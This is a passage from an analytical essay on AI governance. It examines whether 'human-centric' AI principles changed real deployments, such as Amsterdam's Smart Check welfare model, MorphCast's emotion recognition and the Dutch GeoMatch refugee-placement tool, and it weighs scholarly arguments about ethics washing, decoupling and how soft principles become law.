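In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. The city shelved the whole project that autumn, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Officials estimated the cost at about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

The city's account of the performance differs from the journalists'. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. If the city was right about performance, poor accuracy wasn't the reason for stopping. The journalists' account is more detailed and is based on figures that the city calculated for them. But they say that caseworkers did no parallel screening during the pilot, so both sides had to compare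 its results with earlier ones.

The accounts agree that the alderman stopped Smart Check mainly because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to defend a biased algorithm, and that other parties "would have rightly criticized" him. The project team had known for some time that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. They wanted about 12 more months to refine the model but did not get them.

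Amsterdam changed its decision, and the change has lasted. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser for the city, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The decision is also more closely linked to a principle than any of the Japanese cases, because the city had made non-discrimination a condition, tested for it, and stopped when it could not show that it had met it. But Dutch equality law already prohibited discrimination. The alderman also had a political reason to be careful, after the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud in a scandal that brought down the national government in 2021. This case therefore rates as a possible effect.

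Applicants didn't necessarily benefit from the decision. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people, according to its own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls the choice "a bit like no decision". By March 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

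### An emotion-reading product leaves Europe and comes back

The AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since 2 February 2025. MorphCast, a company founded in Italy and now based in California, sells software that reads emotions from people's faces, including a plug-in that measures attention and emotion during Zoom meetings. MorphCast's founder, Stefano Bargagni, said the company faced "the threat of extinction" when the European Parliament backed a ban during negotiations over the Act, according to Science|Business' *Artificial Intelligence Act restrictions mean make or break*.

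In a privacy policy from September 2025, MorphCast (2025) stated that it did not offer its services in the EU or China. On 29 May 2026, MorphCast (2026) announced that its products were available in the EU again, but did not explain why it had left. The timing suggests that the AI Act was a reason, but the Act doesn't apply in China, so the company may have had other reasons for at least part of its withdrawal.

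When MorphCast returned, EU legislators were about to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition outside the banned settings. The company stressed that it had put its core model on the market before the Act and had not retrained it since. An unchanged model may qualify for the Act's exemption for older high-risk systems, so companies could have a reason not to retrain a model even if retraining would make it less biased.

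The ban probably did change the company's contracts. MorphCast's terms of use (2026), which took effect in March, cite the AI Act and prohibit customers both inside and outside the EU from inferring employees' emotions to make decisions about hiring, discipline, performance or dismissal.

However, the workplace clause is narrower than the Act. Suppose a manager in Lyon uses the Zoom plug-in to see which of her staff look bored, but makes no decision about anyone's job. The Act bans this, but the clause doesn't mention it, so she would have to notice the company's general rule against illegal uses. MorphCast's software also runs on the customer's device, which probably makes it harder for the company to find out.

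The label may have affected MorphCast, which stopped selling to Europeans for a time and wrote a rule derived from the Act into its terms. But the company's reason for leaving is unclear, it has come back, and the ban owes at least as much to campaigners and Parliament as to the label. UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock* reported in April 2026 that other vendors were also still selling emotion features for workplaces. It points out that software may lawfully note that someone is smiling, as long as it does not conclude that the person is happy. Some vendors may therefore only have to relabel a chart to comply.

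### A Dutch system that went ahead despite a warning

GeoMatch recommends where in the Netherlands refugees with a residence permit should live, based on a prediction of where they are most likely to find work. Researchers from Stanford University and ETH Zurich developed the algorithm, and COA, the Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers, began piloting it in 2021. The EU's guidelines, which include a non-discrimination requirement, were two years old by then.

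COA had independent bodies assess the project's risks, and one of their reports warned that some variables were clearly related to ethnicity and that "this creates a high risk of discrimination". According to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, researchers from the university and two journalists found the warning in confidential documents. They also found that education and work experience had little effect on the predictions, even though the system was meant to help people find jobs.

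COA went ahead with the pilot anyway and moved to a further trial phase in 2025. The principle had made it into a written risk assessment, as most principles do not, but it had no visible effect on the decision. Amsterdam also went ahead with its Smart Check pilot after a similar warning, but it had published the algorithm's details, and an alderman had to answer for the results in a public meeting. COA kept its assessments confidential, which probably made them easier to disregard.

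### What decided each case

| System | What happened | What seems to have decided it | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| National child-protection tool | Agency put the rollout on hold | Test results | No shown effect |
| Mie's child-protection tool | In use when a child died | Workload and speed | No shown effect |
| JR East cameras | Company dropped the search for former prisoners and kept other uses | Press report and public criticism | No shown effect |
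| Recruit's job applicant scores | Company ended the service | Privacy law | No shown effect |
| IBM Japan's pay reviews | Company kept the AI and agreed to explain it | Labour law and a persistent union | No shown effect |
| SyRI | State stopped using it | Human rights treaty | No shown effect |
| Smart Check | City ended it after a pilot | Test results, judged against a rule on discrimination, and political risk | Possible effect |
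| MorphCast | Company left the EU, returned, and restricted workplace use | Probably the AI Act | Possible effect |
| GeoMatch | Agency went ahead | Hopes of better job prospects for refugees | No shown effect |

The label by itself decided none of the nine cases. Older law decided three, test results two and public criticism one. The AI Act, the only binding rule here that legislators linked to the label, probably decided one. Nine hand-picked cases can't give a reliable rate, but older law had an advantage that would probably hold in a larger sample. The people who objected to SyRI, Recruit and IBM Japan could complain to a body with legal powers or had one acting for them, while JR East's critics could only use publicity.

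Test results work differently because they depend on the organisation deciding in advance what counts as failure. The Children and Families Agency and Amsterdam both had a result they were unwilling to accept. COA had a written warning about discrimination but, as far as the record shows, no rule that such a warning would stop the project.

### Did the label work behind the scenes?

A defender of the label could say that this way of counting is unfair. The label may have led Amsterdam to test for bias, and it may have given JR East's critics and IBM Japan's union the words for their objections. If so, the label took effect through the tests and protests, and they were not separate causes.

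Amsterdam is the best candidate. Equality law prohibits discrimination but did not require the city to test its caseworkers for bias, reweight the training data or give journalists several versions of the model. These are standard recommendations of the responsible-AI movement, and the Pulitzer Center article cites the OECD's 2019 principles as one of the movement's foundations. Without the tests, the city might well have gone on using a biased model for years without knowing.

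But other authorities had access to the same principles and did not run such tests. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. So the principles alone were not enough to make a public body test its software. Bodaar says Amsterdam was different because it had "learned from the things that happened before us", meaning the earlier scandals. Officials may have learned how to test from the guidance, after the scandals had convinced them that they should.

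A document from the start of the Smart Check project could settle whether the label had an effect. If a project plan from 2019 or 2020 made the bias test a condition of going live and cited the EU's guidelines as the reason, Smart Check would be close to a clear example of the label having an effect. If the plan cited equality law or the childcare scandal instead, there would be little reason to credit the label. For the Children and Families Agency, the equivalent evidence would be a reference to Japan's AI guidelines in the contract or test plan that set the pass mark.

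The argument that the label gave critics their vocabulary is weaker, because they would have had most of it without the label. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected that Smart Check affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate. Both terms come from human rights law, and SyRI's opponents had already used them to win in court. IBM Japan's union raised concerns about privacy, discrimination and automation bias. Privacy and discrimination are old legal issues, and psychologists were studying automation bias in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s.

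Showing that the label helped stop a deployment would take evidence that the organisation took an appeal to the Social Principles seriously. Examples would be minutes of a JR East meeting where managers discussed whether the plan was compatible with the principles, or the arguments that IBM Japan's lawyers prepared for the labour commission. A protest letter quoting the principles wouldn't be enough on its own, because opponents will quote whatever supports them.

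The label might also have stopped systems before anyone announced them. In one of the few attempts to check, the Dutch government asked every ministry in November 2024 which of its AI systems the AI Act was about to prohibit, and which of these it had switched off. The Ministry of the Interior's reply to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), reports that no ministry was using a prohibited system and that none had stopped using one because of the exercise.

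The answer could mean that the ministries had already abandoned such systems, that they never wanted them, or that they classified their own software leniently. The ministries classified their own systems and had to supply details only of those they considered prohibited, so the government has no central list of the systems they examined. It also did not ask which projects they had rejected at the planning stage, or why.

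## Do vague principles constrain builders or mainly give them legitimacy?

The "human-centric" label did not by itself decide any of the nine deployment cases, yet governments and companies keep writing principles for AI. Ben Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, cites an analysis of 36 prominent sets of AI principles, in which the number of sets rose from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018. Drafting principles takes time and money, so the organisations that adopt them presumably expect something back. Sceptics say they gain legitimacy, meaning that the public, customers and other governments accept their conduct as proper, whether or not it has changed.

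### The sceptical argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A principle constrains a company only if it excludes some system that the company would otherwise have built.
2. Principles such as "AI should be human-centric" are too vague to exclude any system.
3. Companies that adopt them still gain the public's trust, and time before legislators act.
4. So the main product of these principles is legitimacy.

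*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) focuses on governments that are unable or unwilling to regulate technology and turn to ethics as the easy option. One of its examples is a conference panel on which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had been at the centre of a scandal over the health data of 1.6 million people, which was transferred without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for that.

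Wagner also criticised the European Commission for planning to base voluntary guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which was already law. Wagner expected the Commission to make the guidelines binding only after companies had repeatedly and publicly broken them.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains why so many organisations can agree on the same words. At least 84 initiatives had published principles by then. People sincerely disagree about what terms like "fairness" and "dignity" mean, and each meaning leads to different product requirements, but the disagreement comes out only when someone tries to write the specification.

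Doctors also work with broad principles, such as respecting a patient's autonomy, with some success. But according to Mittelstadt, medicine has four things that AI development lacks: a common aim, a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, whereas the company that sells a hiring tool, the employer who buys it and the rejected applicant share no such aim.

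*The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) makes the harshest case against AI principles. Munn calls them meaningless, isolated in an industry and an education system that mostly ignore ethics, and toothless. He also thinks they do harm by diverting money and people from more effective work, such as auditing systems and checking their accuracy. This last claim is true only if the people who write principles would otherwise do audits, and a philosopher on an ethics panel probably wouldn't.

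There is a gap between steps 3 and 4, because a principle that excludes nothing when an organisation adopts it might still lead someone to write a rule that excludes something. Most defences of principles rely on that possibility.

### One product, six texts

Step 2 is easier to judge with an example. Suppose a company sells software that infers from call-centre workers' voices whether they are irritated, bored or cheerful, and gives their supervisor a score for each worker. The employer uses the scores to set bonuses.

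| Text | May the company sell it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's Social Principles (2019) | Unclear | People should not use AI to control others' behaviour for the sake of efficiency, which is close to what the supervisor is doing, but nobody decides what counts as control |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business (2026) | Yes, with care | The rule on emotions is about manipulating them, and this software reads them. The company should keep its profiling accurate and avoid "inappropriate purposes" |
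| OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | Yes, with safeguards | The company should respect privacy, dignity and labour rights, and staff should know about the system |
| G7 code (2023) | Not covered | The code is for developers of the most advanced AI, and it has no rule on emotion recognition |
| EU ethics guidelines (2019) | Yes, with a warning | The experts were concerned about involuntary uses of biometric data, such as lie detection, but did not rule them out |
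| EU AI Act (2024) | No | The Act bans inferring emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons |

A critic could use any of the first five texts to argue that the software is wrong, usually by appealing to dignity. The vendor could use the same texts to defend the software, and might say that the scores help supervisors notice who is having a bad day and offer them a break. Nobody has the job of choosing between these readings, so the vendor can go ahead.

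For this product, the sceptics are right about step 2. But vagueness is only part of the reason, since a voluntary rule can be precise. Microsoft adopted its Responsible AI Standard voluntarily, and it withdrew its emotion-inference feature when it introduced the second version. A legal duty can also be vague, like the AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but a court can eventually settle what it means. A company that adopts a vague principle decides its meaning alone.

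The AI Act's ban is precise enough to have clear limits. Under the Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions, which use almost the same example, a call centre may not track its employees' anger through webcams or voice recognition, but it may track its customers' anger. It may also use the software to train staff if the results aren't shared with the personnel department and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. The Commission also reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's voice. A vendor could therefore transcribe each call and score the words instead, and staff might notice little difference.

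Gulotta (2026), in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, repeats other scholars' criticism that the exceptions reduce the Act's prohibitions to mere restrictions, and worries that the Commission is interpreting the prohibitions too leniently. For example, the Commission does not count bruises or temporary discomfort as significant harm under the ban on manipulation.

A vague principle has an advantage here. "Do not use AI to control people for the sake of efficiency" applies to a transcript as much as to a voice, so vendors can't escape it by changing the input. But this only helps staff if someone with authority applies the principle, such as a judge deciding how far the ban extends.

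### What adopters gain

Sociologists had a theory of this kind of behaviour long before AI ethics. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations have similar departments, policies and procedures, often with little connection to their daily work, because society has come to regard these structures as the mark of a proper organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources and makes an organisation more likely to survive, even if they don't improve its work.

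The approved structures often conflict with getting work done, so organisations keep them separate from daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave goals vague, turn inspections into a ceremony and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, in their example, "treat, not cure, patients". They can always show that they provided treatment, but their cure rates might embarrass them.

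Decoupling does not require anyone to be dishonest. Meyer and Rowan describe staff who believe in the official structure and work hard behind the scenes to make things run well. In many cases, decoupling therefore explains AI principles better than ethics washing does. For example, a company's ethics team may sincerely believe in dignity while the team that builds the emotion software works to a sales target.

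The theory also predicts that decoupling will be worst where buyers can't easily inspect what they are buying. A carmaker has to keep its procedures closer to what it produces than a school does, because a car is easier to inspect than an education. By the same reasoning, we would expect companies to take more care over a stop button, which a customer can press, than over respect for dignity. The reports on the G7 code fit this pattern. Companies described policies and testing programmes at length, gave few error rates, and told interviewers that they were writing partly for governments, customers and the public.

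The evidence that principles help companies delay regulation is weaker. Floridi (2019), a member of the EU's expert group, lists five risks, including "ethics lobbying", the use of ethics to delay or replace good legislation. Another member, Thomas Metzinger, told European university leaders that companies cultivate ethical debates to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation, according to Times Higher Education. He was speaking after Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre. Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, describes a "virtue economy" in which large technology companies are the buyers and university ethics labs are the suppliers.

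The head of the Munich centre, Christoph Lütge, replied that the centre had no obligation to Facebook and that "what counts for ethics is the outcome", whatever the company's motives. That is a fair standard, and it applies to critics too, because a company's bad motive for adopting a principle doesn't show that the principle had no effect. But it also means that defenders of the centre, or of any set of principles, have to point to an outcome.

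Wagner offers six minimum conditions for telling serious ethical commitments from the thin kind:

- early and regular participation by everyone with a stake;
- independent outside oversight;
- openness about how and why the organisation took its decisions;
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them;
- no using ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights;
- a clear account of how the commitments relate to the law, including what happens when they conflict.

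The EU's expert group did reasonably well on participation, receiving more than 500 comments on its draft. Japan's ministries tell companies plainly that existing laws still apply. Google failed on stability when it deleted its list of prohibited applications. None of the voluntary schemes has independent oversight of what companies do. Oversight is probably the most important condition, because an outsider who can look inside the company could expose failures on several of the others.

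### Is it a mistake to dismiss ethics?

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) objects to companies using the language of ethics as a shield. She also objects to critics who respond by reducing ethics to company boards and codes and dismissing moral philosophy as an ivory-tower pursuit. Bietti wants to keep ethics as a way of reasoning that people can use to question any practice, including self-regulation.

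The call-centre software is a good example. Many objections to emotion recognition, like the scientific doubts that Microsoft cited, are about accuracy, and a vendor can answer those by improving the model. But if the objection is the moral one that an employer shouldn't know what its staff feel at all, a more accurate product is worse. EU legislators used both kinds of argument for the ban, citing doubts about the science as well as the intrusiveness of the systems and the imbalance of power at work.

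Bietti is right only if ethical reasoning can change someone's mind about a product, and the ban suggests that it can. But this defends ethics as an activity, so a sceptic can accept it and still think that "human-centric" on a company's website achieves nothing.

### Does vagueness help people agree?

Other defenders say that people who would never accept precise principles can agree on vague ones. There is sometimes a technical reason to stay general, too. As Amsterdam's welfare algorithm showed, a system often can't satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once. A guideline that fixed one measure for all systems would be wrong for some of them, so it may be better to state the general value and require each developer to choose a measure, explain the choice and publish it.

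This defence works only if someone makes the choice later. Amsterdam did, and could say which kind of error it had tried to equalise. Most companies that reported on the G7 code were not that specific. Agreeing on general words can also replace the harder task of agreeing on specific limits, as when the EU's expert group dropped its red lines. The group reached a consensus without them, and legislators later banned some of the same practices, so the softer text didn't prevent the ban, though it is harder to show that it helped.

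### Can soft principles harden into law?

The OECD set a precedent in 1980, when it adopted non-binding privacy guidelines with eight principles for handling personal data. The next year the Council of Europe adopted Convention 108, a binding treaty with similar principles, and Gulotta dates Europe's concern with the circulation of data to that year. The EU passed a data protection directive in 1995 and the GDPR in 2016. The link to the OECD is clearest in Australia, where the preamble to the Privacy Act 1988 lists the OECD's recommendation as one reason for the Act. A documented link like this is missing for "human-centric AI" in nearly every case so far.

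The precedent is limited, however, because the OECD guidelines helped existing legal ideas spread and converge but didn't start them. Sweden had a national data law in 1973, and West Germany and France followed later that decade, all before the OECD issued its guidelines. The OECD was partly trying to stop differences between national laws from obstructing the flow of data across borders.

The privacy principles were also much more definite. One of them bars organisations from using personal data for a purpose other than the one they specified when collecting it, unless the person consents or the law allows it. A company that sold its customers' addresses to an advertiser without their consent could see that it had broken this principle. "Human-centric" gives companies no such test. The parts of today's AI texts most like the 1980 guidelines are the specific ones, such as the OECD's request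 that people be able to challenge a system's output.

Principles become binding only where politicians want a law. The United States adopted the same guidelines in 1980, and more than forty years later it still had no general federal privacy law.

### Can critics hold companies to their promises?

A public commitment can also become evidence against the company that made it. Everalbum, an American company that ran a photo storage app, told users it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the feature was on by default for most of them. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. None of the voluntary codes has affected an AI system this strongly.

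Everalbum's statement was specific enough to be false, unlike "our AI is human-centric". If the call-centre vendor promised that staff could switch off the emotion score when they could not, a regulator would have a specific false claim to act on. O'Hara (2026) writes in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* that there is no legal demand to be ethical, but in many countries the law does forbid companies to deceive customers. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its principles vague.

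Critics can also shame a company without going to court, but the company can then withdraw the commitment, as Google did when it deleted the list its critics had been quoting.

### Do principles change a profession?

Some philosophers think that the sceptics misunderstand what principles are for, and that the main value of principles may be cultural. Doctors used to assume that they knew best. Once respect for patients' autonomy became a central principle of medicine, doctors began to see their job differently, and those who disregarded it risked their colleagues' disapproval. The principle also makes legal rules work better. A doctor who believes in autonomy will make sure patients understand an operation before they sign the consent form, rather than just getting the signature. Similarly, an engineer who cares about the people a system judges might give overseers the time and information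 to disagree with it, rather than just adding an override button.

For this to work in AI, developers would have to absorb the principles, have the power to act on them, and face consequences among their peers for ignoring them. There is little sign that developers have absorbed them. In one experiment, reminding developers of a professional code made no observable difference. Munn cites interviews at five companies developing AI in which everyone thought ethics was important but said their development practices did not take it into account.

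Medicine's history is also weak evidence that principles constrain people on their own. According to Mittelstadt, Americans formalised their research ethics in response to scandals, above all the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which set up the commission that wrote the Belmont Report, the best-known American statement of the principles. So the law came first, and the principles took hold in hospitals and universities where review boards could block a study.

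Those who make the cultural argument generally accept this. They want principles as well as binding rules, so they and the sceptics now mainly disagree about what principles add once there are rules. One test would be to compare employers after December 2027, when they will have the same legal duties on human oversight. If those that had taken principles seriously give their recruiters more time per applicant than the others do, that would be some evidence for the cultural argument.

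### Would the law have come anyway?

Most of the effects that defenders credit to the label come through the AI Act, so it matters whether the EU would have passed similar rules without the label. The ban on emotion recognition at work is a useful test. The Commission had done the most to promote the "human-centric" label and had used it since before its expert group reported, but its 2021 proposal would have let an employer use the call-centre software if it met the requirements for high-risk systems and staff knew about it. Two months later, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on inferring emotions, with exceptions such as health and research. Parliament added the workplace ban to its text in 2023.

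Regulators could already use older law against similar software. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints, well over half a million euros, under the GDPR for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer-service calls, and ordered it to stop. The AI Act's workplace ban would not have protected those customers.

American legislators have also regulated similar products without using the "human-centric" label. In 2019 Illinois passed a law requiring employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews. The bill was already in the legislature when the OECD adopted its AI principles that May.

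Japan, the United States and the EU's members that belong to the OECD all adopted its principles in 2019, but by the summer of 2024 only the EU had a general AI law with large fines. Adopting principles was clearly not enough to produce such a law, though it is harder to say whether it was necessary. Krištofík (2026), in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the expert group's recommendations informed the Act and that political negotiation and lobbying then modified them. The guidelines may therefore have had some influence on an earlier draft even where they differ from the Act.

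The label more plausibly affected what the law contains than whether it exists. Fear of AI, the example of the GDPR and interest in a single market would probably have led the EU to pass some statute anyway. Without the expert group, though, that statute might not have included a separate duty to design systems for human oversight.

Sceptics have the same difficulty when they say that principles delayed regulation. The Commission proposed the Act two years after the ethics guidelines, which is quick for the EU, though the group's work on the guidelines held up its advice on legislation. Japan is a stronger example of delay, since seven years passed between the Social Principles and the first outline of a bill with penalties. But its government was reluctant to regulate AI for economic reasons and might have waited just as long without the principles.

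Mittelstadt wrote in 2019 that the principled approach would count as a success if it led to a unified legal framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data AI systems process. By that test, it has been about half a success. The AI Act is a unified framework, so Wagner's fear that the Commission would stop at guidance proved wrong, but its duties mostly concern the product. A doctor must put the patient first, whereas the maker of a hiring system must document it, test it and allow for oversight, and may still put its customer, the employer, ahead of the applicant.

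### Is "the human" the wrong thing to centre?

Some critics would object to the label even if it were precise and binding. Krištofík argues that "human-centric" rests on an outdated opposition between people and machines and treats everything else as background. In the expert group's definition, animals and plants matter as part of "the human ecosystem". He also quotes Floridi's view that the approach is "anachronistic" and "trivially true".

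A system for managing chicken sheds, for example, might use cameras to find the highest density at which the birds still grow. It could be safe, transparent and fair to the farm's workers, and it would make the meat cheaper. The definition requires the developer to give the chickens "consideration", but writing a paragraph about them could meet that requirement.

Defenders can point out that the EU's definition of human-centric AI mentions future generations and other living beings, and that the AI Act lists environmental protection among its aims. But Krištofík notes that legislators added the environment to Article 1 late, and the Act sets no limit on how much energy or water a system may use. Mesarčík and Slosiarová (2026), in *Between Principle and Practice*, also find the Act lacking. They compare it with digital humanism, a school of thought that expects technology to protect both people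 and the environment, and conclude that it only partly meets those principles. Their approach suggests that legislators could protect nature better without giving up their focus on people.

A more practical reply is that laws need people to enforce them, whatever they protect. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, one of the least human-centred laws any country has passed. Two human guardians act for the river, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with interests in it. Guardians might also work for the chickens or for a wetland beside a data centre, but they would need an office, a budget and the right to sue.

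Krištofík's alternative wouldn't provide these by itself. He proposes a jurisprudence based partly on Floridi's information ethics, in which everything that exists has some inherent value as part of a shared informational environment. This may be sound as a philosophical position, but it is a worse rule for builders than "human-centric" because it is even harder to think of a system it would exclude.

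The objection about groups is more useful, because human rights law mostly protects individuals. An individual call-centre worker can't refuse the software without risking her job, and the harm to her may be too small to take to court. In Germany, employees can object as a group through an elected works council. An employer can't introduce any technical device for monitoring staff until the council agrees or an arbitration panel decides. This gives the staff of a German call centre a way to stop the transcript-scoring version, which the AI Act may not cover. The right dates from 1972, so it doesn't come from AI principles.

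Institutions can also suffer harm that no individual could complain about. If every court in a country drafted its judgments with the same model, each defendant might get a competent decision while judges gradually stopped developing the law in different directions. The OECD and the G7 mention democracy and the rule of law alongside human-centred values, so their members have noticed this kind of harm. But they leave each company to decide whether its own product contributes to the harm, and no single company's product would.
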